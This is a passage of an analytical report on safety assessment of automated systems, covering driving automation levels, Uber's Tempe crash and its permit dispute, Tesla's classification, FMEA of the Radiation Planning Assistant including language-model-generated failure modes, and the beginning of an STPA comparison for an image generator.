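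The boundary between Levels 2 and 3 matters most. A Level 2 feature can steer, accelerate and brake, but the driver has to watch the road constantly. With a Level 3 feature, she may stop watching but must take over promptly when the system signals her to. Simmons Wavelength's *Level of Driving Automation* adds that she must also respond to relevant failures elsewhere in the vehicle.

SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2018) lists the purposes of its levels, which include clarifying the driver's role and settling the scope of laws. The levels impose no requirements on the systems and do not measure risk. A Level 4 shuttle crossing a university campus at 10 mph is probably less dangerous than a Level 2 feature in use on a wet motorway at 70 mph.

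Some safety equipment does not affect a car's level. SAE International leaves automatic emergency braking out of the scale because the braking intervenes only for a moment and does not change the driver's role. A Level 2 car therefore remains Level 2 if a company switches this braking off.

California's testing rules depend on a similar distinction. State law defines an autonomous vehicle as one with technology that can drive it without a person's "active physical control or monitoring", and excludes driver assistance that lacks this capability. In draft rules of September 2016, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (California DMV, 2016) matched this definition to Levels 3, 4 and 5. A company needs a permit to test such a vehicle on public roads, but not to test a Level 2 feature.

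### Uber's cars in San Francisco

On 14 December 2016, Uber began offering rides in self-driving Volvos in San Francisco without a permit, though twenty companies already had one. The same day, the chief counsel of California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) told Uber to stop. Etopia News' *DMV chief counsel warns Uber about operating self-driving cars* (2016) reproduces his letter, in which he explains that permits ensure that companies can pay for damage and have trained their test drivers. Permit holders must also report collisions and any time they had to disengage the technology for safety reasons.

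Anthony Levandowski, who led Uber's self-driving programme, replied in *Statement from Anthony Levandowski on Self-Driving in San Francisco* that the law did not apply. He argued that Uber's cars were not autonomous because they could not yet drive without a human monitor. He compared them with Tesla's Autopilot, a driver-assistance feature that thousands of Californians used without a permit.

His comparison had some merit, because the person behind the wheel had much the same job in both cars. But a prototype nearly always needs a person to monitor it, which is one reason to test it. If that need exempted a car from the rules, companies would have to get a testing permit only once their software was good enough to drive unmonitored. The testing rules the department adopted in 2014 also assumed a monitor, since they required a driver inside the vehicle (California DMV, 2017).

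Uber also used its cars' bad driving to argue for lighter regulation. Witnesses recorded its Volvos failing to stop at red lights. Thanawala (2016) reports in *Uber pulls self-driving cars from California roads* that Uber said one of these incidents showed why its cars needed constant monitoring and therefore no permit. Thanawala points out that operating without a permit arguably gave Uber a competitive advantage, because permit holders' reports of crashes and human takeovers are public.

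In *'Department of Motor Vehicles' Communication to Uber*, the state's lawyers, Neri and Tigno (2016), threatened to seek an injunction. On 21 December the department moved to revoke the registrations of 16 cars, formally because they were not properly marked as test vehicles. Uber withdrew the cars before a court could rule on the definition. According to Fortune (2017), Uber moved them to Arizona, which had fewer regulations, but gave in the following March and obtained the $150 California permit.

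The dispute depended on whether to classify a car by what it can do now or by what its maker is trying to build. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, later considered the maker's aim. Its report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) described Uber's system as intended to provide Level 4 automation. Classifying by aim suits prototypes better, but officials must then find out what a company intends.

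### Tesla's Level 2 classification

Tesla's intentions were less clear. In 2020 it began piloting City Streets, a feature that steers through urban traffic and is part of a package Tesla sold as "Full Self-Driving". Its lawyers told the California DMV that the feature was Level 2. According to Axios' *Tesla says "Full Self-Driving" software doesn't actually make cars autonomous* (2021), Tesla wrote in November 2020 that the software could not recognise or respond to emergency vehicles, construction zones or debris on the road, among other things.

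A month later, Tesla wrote that the feature would remain Level 2 even after its full release. Tesla did not expect improvements that would shift responsibility for the entire driving task to the system, according to its explanation quoted in The Deep Dive. Around the same time, Tesla chief executive Elon Musk was promising a Level 5 system by the end of the year, Electrek reports.

Both statements could describe the same software at different stages, but only the lawyers' statement affected its classification. Under that classification, Tesla's customers could use City Streets on public roads without the permit, trained test drivers or disengagement reports that California required of companies testing autonomous vehicles.

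The department initially accepted this position. Videos of dangerous driving then led Gonzalez, chair of the state senate's transport committee, to ask whether the trials endangered the public. In January 2022, the department said it was reconsidering whether the software should stay outside its rules (Hawkins, *California is 'revisiting' Tesla's Full Self-Driving beta in light of 'dangerous' videos*).

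The department later took action over Tesla's advertising. Tesla's website had described a system that could make trips with "no action required by the person in the driver's seat". After a five-day hearing in July 2025, an administrative law judge concluded that the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" were misleading and proposed suspending Tesla's manufacturing and dealer licences for 30 days. According to California DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025), the department adopted the findings that December but softened the penalty, giving Tesla 60 days to address its use of the name "Autopilot" before a suspension of its dealer licence.

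Tesla had already added "(Supervised)" to "Full Self-Driving", and it avoided suspension in California by dropping "Autopilot" from its marketing there (California DMV, *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension*, 2026). Full Self-Driving is now called "Tesla Assisted Driving" in Europe, according to Lambert's *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback* (2026).

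These decisions made the advertising more accurate without bringing the software under the testing rules. The department's case against the names supported Tesla's classification. The advertisements were misleading because the cars could not operate as autonomous vehicles, and cars that cannot do so do not need a permit.

The software's level also does not depend on how much people use it. TechSpot's *Some Tesla owners are using Full Self-Driving for 95% of their trips* (2026) explains that Full Self-Driving is still a Level 2 feature and that the driver remains responsible throughout. By contrast, the European court that ruled on SCHUFA's credit scores considered how heavily lenders relied on them. A comparable test for cars would be based on how often drivers intervene and whether they are watching the road.

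Tesla plans to remove the human monitor. It now aims to offer unsupervised driving in customers' cars in the second quarter of 2027, according to Lambert (2026) in *Tesla pushes unsupervised FSD to Q2 2027, and only inside Robotaxi zones*. The feature would no longer fit Level 2, because nobody in the car would have to watch the road.

Outsiders may learn little about what happens inside a Level 2 system before a crash. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median*, describes how a Tesla crossed a highway median and killed a man. Tesla's redacted data show that driver assistance was engaged. The level identifies who should have been watching, but an investigator would also want to know what the software detected and when it could have braked. The NTSB obtained that information in Uber's case.

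### The last six seconds in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car was driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, at about 44 mph. It was a Volvo XC90 with Uber's own sensors and software, and one operator sat behind the wheel. A 49-year-old woman was pushing a bicycle across the road where there was no pedestrian crossing. The car hit her at 39 mph and killed her.

The NTSB found from the software's records that the system first detected the woman with radar and then tracked her mainly with lidar, which measures distances with laser light.

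| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted movement or response |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No path that crosses the car's |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between travelling along the next lane and stationary |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
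| 2.5 | Bicycle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary and partly in the car's lane; the car plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; the system detects an emergency but holds back braking |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | An alert sounds and the system plans to slow the car gradually |

The operator's phone had been streaming a television programme throughout the trip. She looked down about six seconds before the crash and looked up about one second before it. She turned the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before the impact and braked 0.7 seconds after it.

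### Failures in steps and between them

The system failed at a single step when it never classified the woman as a pedestrian. The next step, predicting her path, also had a gap. The software assigned likely goals to the objects it recognised, so it predicted that a vehicle in a lane would continue along that lane. It did not assign the goal of crossing the road to pedestrians away from a crossing, although it could still predict that movement if it consistently classified someone as a pedestrian and measured their speed.

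A wrong classification need not have been fatal. The software also used an object's earlier positions to predict where it would go, but it discarded them every time the classification changed and treated the woman as a new object with no known movement. A system needs at least two positions to detect that an object is moving sideways, and after each change this system had only her latest. If it had kept her earlier positions, it could have detected something moving steadily towards the car's lane, whether it classified her as a vehicle or a bicycle.

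This failure lay in the link between classification and prediction. An engineer who tested the two separately might have accepted both, because classifiers make mistakes and a predictor can reasonably treat a genuinely new object as having no history. The software reported no sensor or system failure during the trip.

Another link was between the software and the operator. Uber worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently, so when avoiding a collision required unusually hard braking, the system waited one second while it checked the danger or the operator took over. It did not alert her when the wait began. STPA is designed to find gaps of this kind between people and machines.

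After the wait, the system would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision. Otherwise, it was designed to give an alert and slow the car gradually, even though a person might have survived a slower impact.

Removing the one-second wait alone would have reduced the impact speed only from 39 mph to roughly 35, because Uber also limited how quickly braking could build up, to 5 metres per second cubed. Uber later raised that limit to 20. With the higher limit and no wait, the impact speed would have been about 23 mph if the maximum braking force stayed the same. These rough calculations ignore any delay in the brakes and rely on the recorded speeds, which imply that the car was about 22 metres from the woman when the system detected the emergency. An analyst who looked only at the wait would have missed how much the limit on braking build-up mattered.

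Volvo had equipped the car with its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians. Uber's system switched both off whenever it was driving, because the two sets of radars could interfere with each other and the brakes could not prioritise conflicting commands. Uber did not fully replace the protection this removed.

Volvo simulated the crash with 20 variations in the woman's movement. Volvo's emergency braking avoided her in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in the result, and the simulation assumed perfect sensors. But Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, sent a standard car of the same model towards a moving dummy with a bicycle, and the car either avoided the dummy or slowed down considerably.

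### Decisions made before the drive

The NTSB identified the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and prevent the crash. While the car was moving, the operator had spent 34 per cent of the time looking down towards where she had put her phone.

Uber filmed its operators and prohibited them from using phones, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings unless somebody had reported a problem. From April 2017 to February 2018, Uber caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed this operator's recordings before the crash.

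Until the autumn of 2017, Uber put two people in each car, one to watch the road and the other to record unusual events on a laptop. It then gave both jobs to one person, with a tablet that made recording simpler. This let the company run more cars, but the only person watching the road now sometimes had to look at a screen, and no colleague was there to notice if she picked up a phone.

The NTSB cites research showing that people are very poor at monitoring automation for failures, especially when failures are rare. Operators had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times, and this operator had completed it 73 times with the software in control. Such an uneventful record may encourage a company to rely on its operators to catch failures just as their attention is getting worse.

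Uber's training staff knew that pedestrians might cross the road away from a crossing, which the software was poorly equipped to handle. They used motorised dummies to teach operators to watch for such pedestrians, and operators told investigators that they routinely met them. Uber had no separate safety department. Its head of operations also acted as safety manager but had no experience in safety management. A safety team could have compared the training course with the software's list of pedestrian goals.

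After the crash, Uber revised its software to keep an object's tracking history when its classification changed, include crossing the road as a possible goal, and remove the one-second wait. It also put a second person back in the car and installed a camera system that sounds a chime when the driver looks away for several seconds. In Uber's simulation, the revised software braked more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and prevented the crash. This is weaker evidence than the Thatcham test because Uber ran the simulation itself and already knew what the software had to handle.

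### What the level could have caught

A level label would have helped Arizona's officials recognise that Uber was testing a system meant to drive by itself, with a person as the main safeguard. They could then have asked how Uber kept that person attentive. But Arizona treated the person's presence as a reason to require less, an argument similar to one California had rejected in 2016. Under an order issued 17 days before the crash, companies testing cars with nobody inside had to confirm in writing that they met a few basic conditions. Uber did not have to submit anything because an operator was always in the car.

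A permit system like California's might not have prevented the crash either. Uber had held a California permit for a year, and San Francisco was one of its five test locations. According to the NTSB, Uber's other Volvos of the same model used the same system as the car in Tempe. The permit required trained operators, but the Tempe operator had completed at least three weeks of training. It also required reports of disengagements, which can even create a bad incentive, because a company can improve its figures by making the software hand over control less readily.

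Uber could have corrected the discarded tracks, the limit on braking and the disabled Volvo system without changing the automation level, so nobody could have identified these problems from the level alone. Someone had to examine how the software's steps worked together, and then what the company expected of its operator.

The guidance Pennsylvania issued four months after the crash addressed the actual failures more directly. For tests above 25 mph, the state asks for either a second operator or enhanced training for a single one, and companies must explain how they will deal with fatigue and inattention. The scheme is voluntary, but all six companies testing in the state at the time of the NTSB's report had received permits.

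The levels are still better than a detailed analysis of steps when people need a quick answer. A driver needs to know before she sets off whether she may stop watching the road, and police officers, insurers and courts need a similarly quick answer after a crash. The level gives them all the same rule without requiring them to estimate the probability of a lidar error. It also gives regulators a clear standard for judging advertisements, as Tesla's case in California showed.

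However, making a driver responsible for watching the road does not make her good at it. The NTSB found that driver inattention and overreliance on the automation were part of the probable cause of two crashes involving Level 2 features, in Florida in 2016 and California in 2018. It had already urged six manufacturers to develop better ways to detect when drivers stop paying attention. In Tempe, the operator looked down for about five seconds and the car gave her no warning. Regulators could keep using the levels to allocate responsibility and separately require any car that depends on a human monitor to respond when that person looks away.

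## Cancer treatment planning: scoring each step with FMEA

Investigators reconstructed the failed steps behind the Tempe crash after it had killed someone. Many hospitals that treat cancer with radiation use failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) to try to find possible failures before they harm a patient. The hospitals rate every step of a process, including those in which a person checks the software.

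Radiotherapy directs high-energy radiation at a tumour while sparing the healthy organs around it. Before treatment, someone must outline the tumour and those organs on a scan, then work out the direction, shape and strength of each beam. Outlining is slow and depends on judgement. Doctors outline the same tumour differently even when they have guidelines, as De Biase, Sijtsema and colleagues (2024) explain in *Clinical adoption of deep learning target auto-segmentation for radiation therapy*.

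The Radiation Planning Assistant automates much of this work. The MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston developed it for clinics in low- and middle-income countries. A clinic uploads a CT scan, and a doctor approves a form containing the prescription. The software then draws outlines, designs the beams and returns a plan for the clinic's staff to review. By early 2026 it had been in clinical use for over a year, according to *Leveraging large language models for heuristic usability assessment of medical software*.

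A scheme that rates whole uses would presumably give treatment planning a single high rating, because a wrong plan can kill the patient. A hospital could not tell from that rating which of the many steps most needs a second check.

### From a process map to a score

*A risk assessment of automated treatment planning and recommendations for clinical deployment* (Kisling, Johnson and colleagues, 2019) analysed an early version of the system, which planned a four-beam treatment for cervical cancer. Three medical physicists, who specialise in the accuracy and safety of radiation doses, and a cancer doctor first mapped the process as 30 steps, from the CT scan to the doctor's approval of the plan. Six physicists confirmed that the map matched practice at their four centres in South Africa and Botswana, which hoped to use the system.

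The three physicists then listed what could go wrong at each step and why, which gave 68 failure modes with 113 causes. For example, the software can choose the wrong isocentre, the point in the body where all the beams must converge. It locates this point from three small markers on the patient's skin, and it can mistake a wire for one of them.

The physicists agreed by discussion on three scores from 1 to 10 for each cause, using a scale recommended by the American Association of Physicists in Medicine. Occurrence (O) is how often the failure is likely to happen, severity (S) is how badly it could harm the patient, and detection (D) is how likely it is to go unnoticed. They based some occurrence scores on tests with about 500 patients' scans. For instance, a software error that happened twice received a 6, which stands for a rate below 0.5 per cent. Most of the failures never happened in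 testing, so the physicists had to estimate how common they would be.

Multiplying the three scores gives the risk priority number (RPN), which can range from 1 to 1,000. The physicists calculated it twice, once for a clinic with ordinary checks and once for a clinic that also used safeguards designed for the Planning Assistant. The table gives five of the results.

| Failure and cause | O × S × D with ordinary checks | O × S × D with added safeguards |
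|---|---|---|
| Wrong isocentre, because of other objects that look like markers | 7 × 9 × 8 = 504 | 7 × 9 × 5 = 315 |
| Wrong isocentre, because of a software error | 4 × 9 × 8 = 288 | 4 × 9 × 4 = 144 |
| Misplaced jaws (the metal blocks that shape the beam), because of a software error | 10 × 7 × 6 = 420 | 10 × 7 × 4 = 280 |
| Incomplete review by the doctor | 3 × 10 × 10 = 300 | 3 × 10 × 10 = 300 |
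| Wrong prescription, because nobody changed the default | 4 × 9 × 7 = 252 | 4 × 9 × 7 = 252 |

One safeguard is a second program that finds the isocentre by a different method and flags the plan if the two results differ. Others compare the plan's settings with expected values or prompt staff with specific questions, such as whether the scan covers enough of the patient's body. The safeguards don't make failures rarer or less harmful, so only the detection scores change. The average RPN fell from 91 to 68, and the number of failures scoring at least 200 fell from 15 to 7.

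The second program catches ordinary software errors well, which halves their detection score from 8 to 4. It is less useful against stray wires, which can confuse both programs. The physicists could easily have missed this difference if they had scored "wrong isocentre" only once instead of scoring each cause separately.

The improvement was an estimate, though. The physicists rated each safeguard as very, moderately or somewhat effective, and assumed that 20, 50 or 80 per cent, respectively, of the previously missed errors would still get through. They chose these percentages through discussion rather than testing. If a clinic had been missing 10 per cent of errors of a certain type, they would assume that a very effective safeguard reduced that to 2 per cent.

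### How multiplying ranks can mislead

With ordinary checks, an incomplete review by the doctor gets the highest possible scores for severity and detection, but its overall score is 300, well below the 420 for misplaced jaws. With the added safeguards, the score for misplaced jaws falls to 280, so the incomplete review now ranks higher, although it is no more dangerous than before.

Putting the jaws first was defensible, since they go wrong far more often. But the three scores are ranks, and multiplying them treats them as amounts. Kornek and Bert (2024), in *Process failure mode and effects analysis for external beam radiotherapy*, give the scale used in their department at a German university hospital. On that scale, staff miss 1 per cent of errors with a detection score of 4 and 20 per cent of those with a score of 8. Going from 4 to 8 therefore doubles the RPN, although staff miss twenty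 times as many errors.

An FMEA that scores failures one at a time also does not capture how they depend on one another. The jaws' detection score is based on a clinic where staff review plans. If the doctor skips the review, that score should rise. If it rose to 10, the RPN with ordinary checks would be 10 × 7 × 10 = 700. An incomplete review does no harm when the plan is good, but it removes a protection against many other failures.

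A very severe failure can also rank near the bottom of the list. *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment* (Gilmore and Rowbottom, 2021) describes an FMEA of lung cancer treatment at a hospital in north-west England. The team scored treatment of the wrong patient 10 for severity but only 2 each for occurrence and detection, because staff check identities and take images before treatment. Its RPN of 40 ranked it 31st out of 36. The top-ranked failure, with an RPN of 400, was giving breathing coaching to patients who did not need it, which can enlarge the area that receives radiation.

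The rank is low partly because the checks are good, but a manager who worked only on the top of the list would have no reason to ask whether staff still did them.

### What action priority tables change

The car industry's 2019 FMEA handbook replaced the RPN with an "action priority" table. Users look up their three scores to find a high, medium or low priority, meaning they must, should or can act, respectively. The table gives the most weight to severity, then occurrence, then detection. Of the 1,000 possible combinations, 318 are high priority, 214 medium and 468 low.

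Kornek and Bert wanted a version that hospitals could adapt to their own scales, so they replaced the table with a weighted sum. The weights that best reproduced the car industry's results in their simulations give this formula:

1.34 × S + 1.20 × O + 0.46 × D

A total of 24.0 or more is very high priority, 19.2 or more is high, 15.5 or more is medium, and anything less is low. A failure is also low priority if its severity or occurrence score is 1.

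The next table applies the formula to failures from the American and British studies. The results are rough because the car industry designed its table for a scale that neither team used.

| Failure | RPN | Weighted sum | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong isocentre from stray objects, ordinary checks | 504 | 24.1 | Very high |
| Wrong isocentre from stray objects, added safeguards | 315 | 22.8 | High |
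| Misplaced jaws, ordinary checks | 420 | 24.1 | Very high |
| Misplaced jaws, added safeguards | 280 | 23.2 | High |
| Incomplete review by the doctor | 300 | 21.6 | High |
| Treating the wrong patient | 40 | 16.7 | Medium |
| Failing to take a scheduled image | 64 | 12.0 | Low |

Treating the wrong patient now ranks above a missed image, which seems right. The doctor's review still ranks below the jaws, so giving severity more weight does not account for failures that depend on one another.

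Adding a check also lowers the weighted sum less than it lowers the RPN. The second isocentre program reduces the RPN for stray objects by 38 per cent but the weighted sum by only 6 per cent. A hospital using the weighted sum would therefore have more reason to prevent the error, for example by removing wires before the scan, than to add another reviewer.

Kornek and Bert found that a failure with an RPN between 90 and 162 could fall into any of their four priority levels, so an RPN in that range is little help in judging urgency. In their simulation of 10,000 random failures, each failure required an average of 1.7 extra safety measures under the car industry's table and 3.6 under the RPN. They caution against drawing strong conclusions from this difference, because both methods use arbitrary thresholds.

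### Testing the reviewers with planted errors

Kornek and Bert left omissions such as "peer review not performed" out of their FMEA template for radiotherapy. They argue that FMEA should be used to find what is wrong with a process, and checklists to make sure people follow it. This keeps the list shorter, but it would have excluded incomplete review, the failure that Kisling and colleagues ranked second after adding their safeguards.

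Later work on the Planning Assistant treated human review as a step that can fail. In *Curbing the Errors From Automated Tools Based On An FMEA*, Nealon, Balter and colleagues (2021) identified 290 failure modes in a newer version, of which 164 also occur in manual planning and 126 were specific to the automated process. The team decided to act on the 21 failures with RPNs above 125. Automation bias, user mistakes and software errors caused the ten highest-scoring failures.

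The team removed unnecessary entries from the user interface and improved the training, then scored the failures again. The mean RPN fell from 56.3 to 33.7 and the highest from 486 to 288. These scores are only the team's own estimates of how much safer the system had become, so experiments with planted errors provide better evidence.

In 2022, Nealon, Court and colleagues published one such experiment in *Development and validation of a checklist for use with automatically generated radiotherapy plans*. Eight physicists each reviewed ten plans, five of which contained a deliberate error, and caught 27 of the 40 errors. After a two-week break, they reviewed ten more plans with a checklist based partly on the FMEA and caught 35 of 40. Practice may explain some of the gain.

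The physicists found the 90-item checklist too long, so the researchers cut it to 18 items and tested the shorter version on physicists in training. Trainees who used it caught 70 per cent of the errors, compared with 53 per cent for those who didn't, but the difference was not statistically significant.

In *Hazard testing to reduce risk in the development of automated planning tools*, Nealon, Douglas and colleagues (2023) tested three earlier points at which someone must approve information before the software continues. Four trainee doctors checking prescriptions caught 75 per cent of the planted errors and said that the form's cramped layout made mistakes easy to overlook. After a redesign, five other trainees caught them all. Radiation therapists checking CT scans caught 13 of 15 errors. Both misses came from one therapist, who pointed out every error aloud but was distracted and approved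 all the scans.

The approval of outlines went much worse. The researchers deleted ten slices from the outline of an area that needed radiation, leaving visible gaps. In the final round, none of the physicists noticed. They had mostly seen the step as an upload they had to complete before planning could continue. Several also said they did not feel comfortable questioning the software's output or the doctors' judgement.

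In the FMEA, this failure had scored 5 for detection, in the middle of the scale. (The published RPN is 120, although 4 × 3 × 5 is 60, so one of the scores may be a misprint.) The experiment does not prove the detection score wrong, because someone could still catch the gaps later. But because of the result, the researchers stopped counting this approval as a check on the outlines and relied on the doctor's final review instead.

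In *Can physics review catch prescription and PTV margin errors in fully automated radiotherapy plans?*, Court, Douglas and colleagues (2026) tested physicists' final check of prostate cancer plans. Five physicists reviewed 20 plans made with a prototype of the Planning Assistant. Doctors add a margin around the target because organs move and patients never lie in exactly the same position. In four of the plans this margin was 3 mm, although the instructions required 4 mm at the back of the prostate and 6 mm elsewhere around it. With the smaller margins, the area that should have been covered typically received less than the required minimum dose.

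The five physicists caught 80 per cent of the wrong prescriptions and never flagged a correct one. Two did not comment on margins and missed all four margin errors. The other three caught all four but also flagged 14, 11 and 6 of the 16 plans with correct margins. The researchers had added "StandardMargin" or "NonStandardMargin" to the name of the outlined area in half of the plans, but these labels made no difference.

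An FMEA would give the three physicists who checked margins an excellent detection score, because the score counts missed errors, not false alarms. In a real clinic, colleagues would probably soon learn to ignore someone who objected to 14 of 16 correct plans. It is also hard to give a single score to a check that depends on which physicist is working that day.

All five physicists worked at the same institution and the study included few errors, so the percentages may not apply elsewhere. The physicists thought the most promising remedy was to give each hospital default margins, so that users rarely have to enter them. The developers are making this change and adding an alert for anyone who alters the default.

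### What language models added

An FMEA can score only the failures that somebody thinks of. *Use of Large Language Models to Enhance Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* (Nair, Court and colleagues, 2026) investigated whether language models could suggest failures that the two earlier analyses of the Planning Assistant had missed. Physicists, software developers and quality engineers used four models, including ChatGPT-4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each person chose a model and wrote their own prompts, and one also gave their model the user manual. The models scored the failures they suggested, and the team then discussed and scored the new failures without looking at the models' scores.

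The models made 190 suggestions. The team rejected 44 as vague, implausible or irrelevant and removed 67 duplicates, which left 79 new failures. Only three scored above 125, and all three concerned responsibility. In the highest-scoring one, staff skip a check because they assume the software or a colleague has done it (8 × 5 × 9 = 360). In the second, people silently leave the work to someone else (8 × 4 × 8 = 256), and in the third, nobody has the job of checking the outlines (6 × 4 × 8 = 192).

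These additions are useful, though they resemble the incomplete reviews and missing checks on the earlier lists. Nair and colleagues argue that the cause is different, because staff are confused about their roles rather than too trusting of the software's plan. The distinction has some practical value, since a hospital can address the confusion by naming the person responsible. Users at two South African centres found the risks plausible but said their departments already assigned these checks to particular staff.

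The models were much less helpful at scoring. Their average severity score was 7.3, compared with 4.1 from the experts, and their average RPN was 110, compared with 36. The team could have corrected for scores that were consistently too high, but the models also ranked the failures differently from the experts. The concordance index, which measures how often two rankings put a pair of items in the same order, was 0.53, while random ranking would give about 0.5.

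The experts' scores are not a proven standard either. Several of the experts had helped to develop the system, which may have made them too confident in it. They also dismissed the suggestion "hesitation to raise concerns or ask questions" as not meaningful, which may have been a mistake. The physicists who overlooked the missing slices in 2023 had described something very similar.

The study had no comparison group that spent the same time looking for failures without a model, so some of the 79 might have emerged from any third attempt. The models were also old by late 2026, and newer ones may score failures better.

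### Comparing the scores with reported incidents

Hospitals can also check an FMEA against the incidents that occur. Gilmore and Rowbottom compared theirs with 38 incidents that staff reported over two years, in which the hospital treated 750 lung patients with the technique. The FMEA had not predicted 13 of them. They cite a similar result from Yang and co-authors, who found that an FMEA of another radiotherapy technique had missed 13 of 33 incidents.

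Nine of the 13 unpredicted incidents in the British study were delays or problems with appointments. In two others, staff failed to take a scheduled image, and in another, nobody told a patient that the aim of the treatment had changed. The team had concentrated on wrong actions and paid less attention to missed or late ones. STPA, the method of looking for unsafe commands and missing feedback, may be better suited to finding these omissions and delays.

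The RPNs were also a poor guide to where incidents would happen. Five failure modes accounted for 18 of the 25 predicted incidents, and their RPNs were only between 54 and 96. The team may still have been right to give other failures much higher scores, because staff can report only the problems they notice, and a failure with a high detection score may happen often without being reported. As far as the hospital knew, none of the 38 incidents harmed a patient.

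The seven team members' initial ratings of severity, occurrence or detection differed by more than five points for 17 of the 34 failures on the first list. Sometimes they had imagined different versions of the same failure. For example, a planner who enters the wrong tissue density might misrepresent a small pocket of gas or an entire lung. The team agreed on final scores at a meeting, but those scores could still be wrong.

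Lists from different hospitals vary too. According to Gilmore and Rowbottom, three Brazilian centres that independently analysed radiosurgery, a very precise form of radiotherapy, identified 135, 104 and 131 failure modes. Other radiosurgery teams listed from 86 to 409. Some of this variation is legitimate, because hospitals use different equipment and include different parts of the process.

### Cost, step size and the temptation to score low

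The British FMEA took 29.5 hours of staff time, nearly half of it from the person who organised the work. Gilmore and Rowbottom cite other radiotherapy analyses that took between 30 and 258 hours. The 2021 analysis of the Planning Assistant by Nealon and colleagues required twenty 90-minute meetings, which would have taken 180 hours of staff time even if only one person from each of the six groups represented had attended. That still left an average of only about six minutes of meeting time for each of the 290 failures. The clinics that most need automated planning are likely to have the least time for such work, although a developer can share its analysis for them to adapt.

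The effort FMEA takes depends largely on how finely a team divides the process. Gilmore and Rowbottom counted a plan that the machine cannot deliver as a single failure, even though it can have several causes. But they divided patient-positioning errors into two groups at 5 mm, because larger errors require a second expert's opinion. The smaller errors scored 252 and the larger ones 105.

*Risk analysis of the Unity 1.5T MR‐Linac adapt‐to‐shape workflow* (Liang, Aliotta and colleagues, 2025) covers a treatment in which staff revise the plan while the patient lies on the table. The team listed 264 failures, counting major and minor versions of some separately. Of the 82 that ranked highest, 46 concerned outlining. They scored from 1 to 5 instead of 1 to 10 to simplify the work. The highest possible RPN on this scale is 125, so no failure could exceed the threshold that MD Anderson used. An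 RPN is therefore hard to interpret outside the team that produced it.

Splitting a failure can also keep it from triggering action. Suppose a failure scores 6 × 5 × 5 = 150 and the hospital acts on anything above 125. If the team divides it into two rarer causes, each with an occurrence score of 5 instead of 6, both score 125 and neither requires action. The patients still face the same risk. This resembles a vendor dividing its hiring software into modest tools, though the hospital team could do it unintentionally.

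A one-point difference in a single score can also change the outcome. In the analysis by Nair and colleagues, biased outlines for particular ethnic groups had an RPN of 105 (5 × 7 × 3). A detection score of 4 instead of 3 would have raised the RPN to 140, above the threshold.

The people who choose the scores often have to do the work that a high score requires, so they have a reason to choose the lower number when in doubt. None of these studies looked for deliberate low scoring, and it is unclear how common it is. An action priority table has fewer levels to argue over, but it does not remove this incentive. Under Kornek and Bert's formula, an occurrence score of 1 makes even a potentially fatal failure low priority. Hospitals could reduce the problem by asking someone outside the project to review scores just below the threshold, and by using test results where they exist.

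### How users defend the method

Many users of FMEA admit that the scores are subjective. Kisling and colleagues write that their results may not represent the system's true risk. They still value the method because it helped them find weaknesses and design safeguards before any patient was at risk. They planned to update the scores as testing continued. The physicists' association also advises against relying on the RPN alone and recommends considering severity separately.

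Gilmore and Rowbottom go further and would stop using the RPN to rank risks in routine reviews of existing services. They instead subtract one from each score and write the three digits side by side, with severity first. Treating the wrong patient then scores 911, which puts it among the top four failures instead of 31st. They also recommend looking for improvements for every failure, whatever its rank. After comparing their FMEA with the incident reports, they added four failures, including delays and missed images.

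There is also some agreement about where the main risks of automated planning lie. In the *Multicentre prospective risk analysis of a fully automated radiotherapy workflow* (2025), eight European centres considered the points where people interact with the system riskier than its technical parts. They worried particularly that staff would lose their skills and fail to recognise bad output for unusual patients.

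These are still expert opinions, but the experiments with planted errors support the concern about human review. They also show how a hospital can measure a detection score instead of guessing it. A department that relies on physicists to catch wrong margins could plant a few in test plans, then count how many its staff find and how many correct plans they reject.

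## An image generator analysed twice, with FMEA and with STPA

Most of the incidents that the British hospital's FMEA had missed were omissions or delays, which an analyst using STPA has to consider for every command in a system. In *Beyond the ML Model*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2023) tried both FMEA and STPA on an AI program that turns a written description into a picture.

They looked at three stages of the product's life. In the first, engineers filter a collection of images and captions to make training data. In the second, a company combines the trained model with safety filters in a public demo. In the third, a filmmaker uses the demo to draft a storyboard for a client. The researchers interviewed eight people who had built, evaluated or managed such models, and held workshops with 15 artists from six countries. Rismani then led an FMEA and an STPA of each stage, spending 10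 to 12 hours on each analysis, and three co-authors commented on the drafts. They used the standard procedures unchanged to find out whether these would reveal social and ethical harm.

### The four steps of STPA

The analyst first lists losses, the things that people value and could lose because of the system. In aviation these are mainly lives and aircraft. For the image generator, they were creativity, diversity, accessibility, efficiency, quality and reputation. The analyst then names the hazards that could lead to those losses. At the filmmaker's stage there were three: she cannot make the video, she cannot make one that meets her client's requirements, or the video spreads false and harmful information.

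In the second step, the analyst draws a diagram of who or what controls what. A controller can be a person, a team or a program. Arrows pointing down show control actions, such as commands or requirements, and arrows pointing up show feedback to the controller on what happened. In this diagram, the client gives the filmmaker requirements, the filmmaker gives the generator prompts (written descriptions of the pictures she wants), and viewers receive a call to action from the finished video.

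The third step is to test each control action for four faults. The table shows the researchers' results for "provide prompts".

| Fault | What happens |
|---|---|
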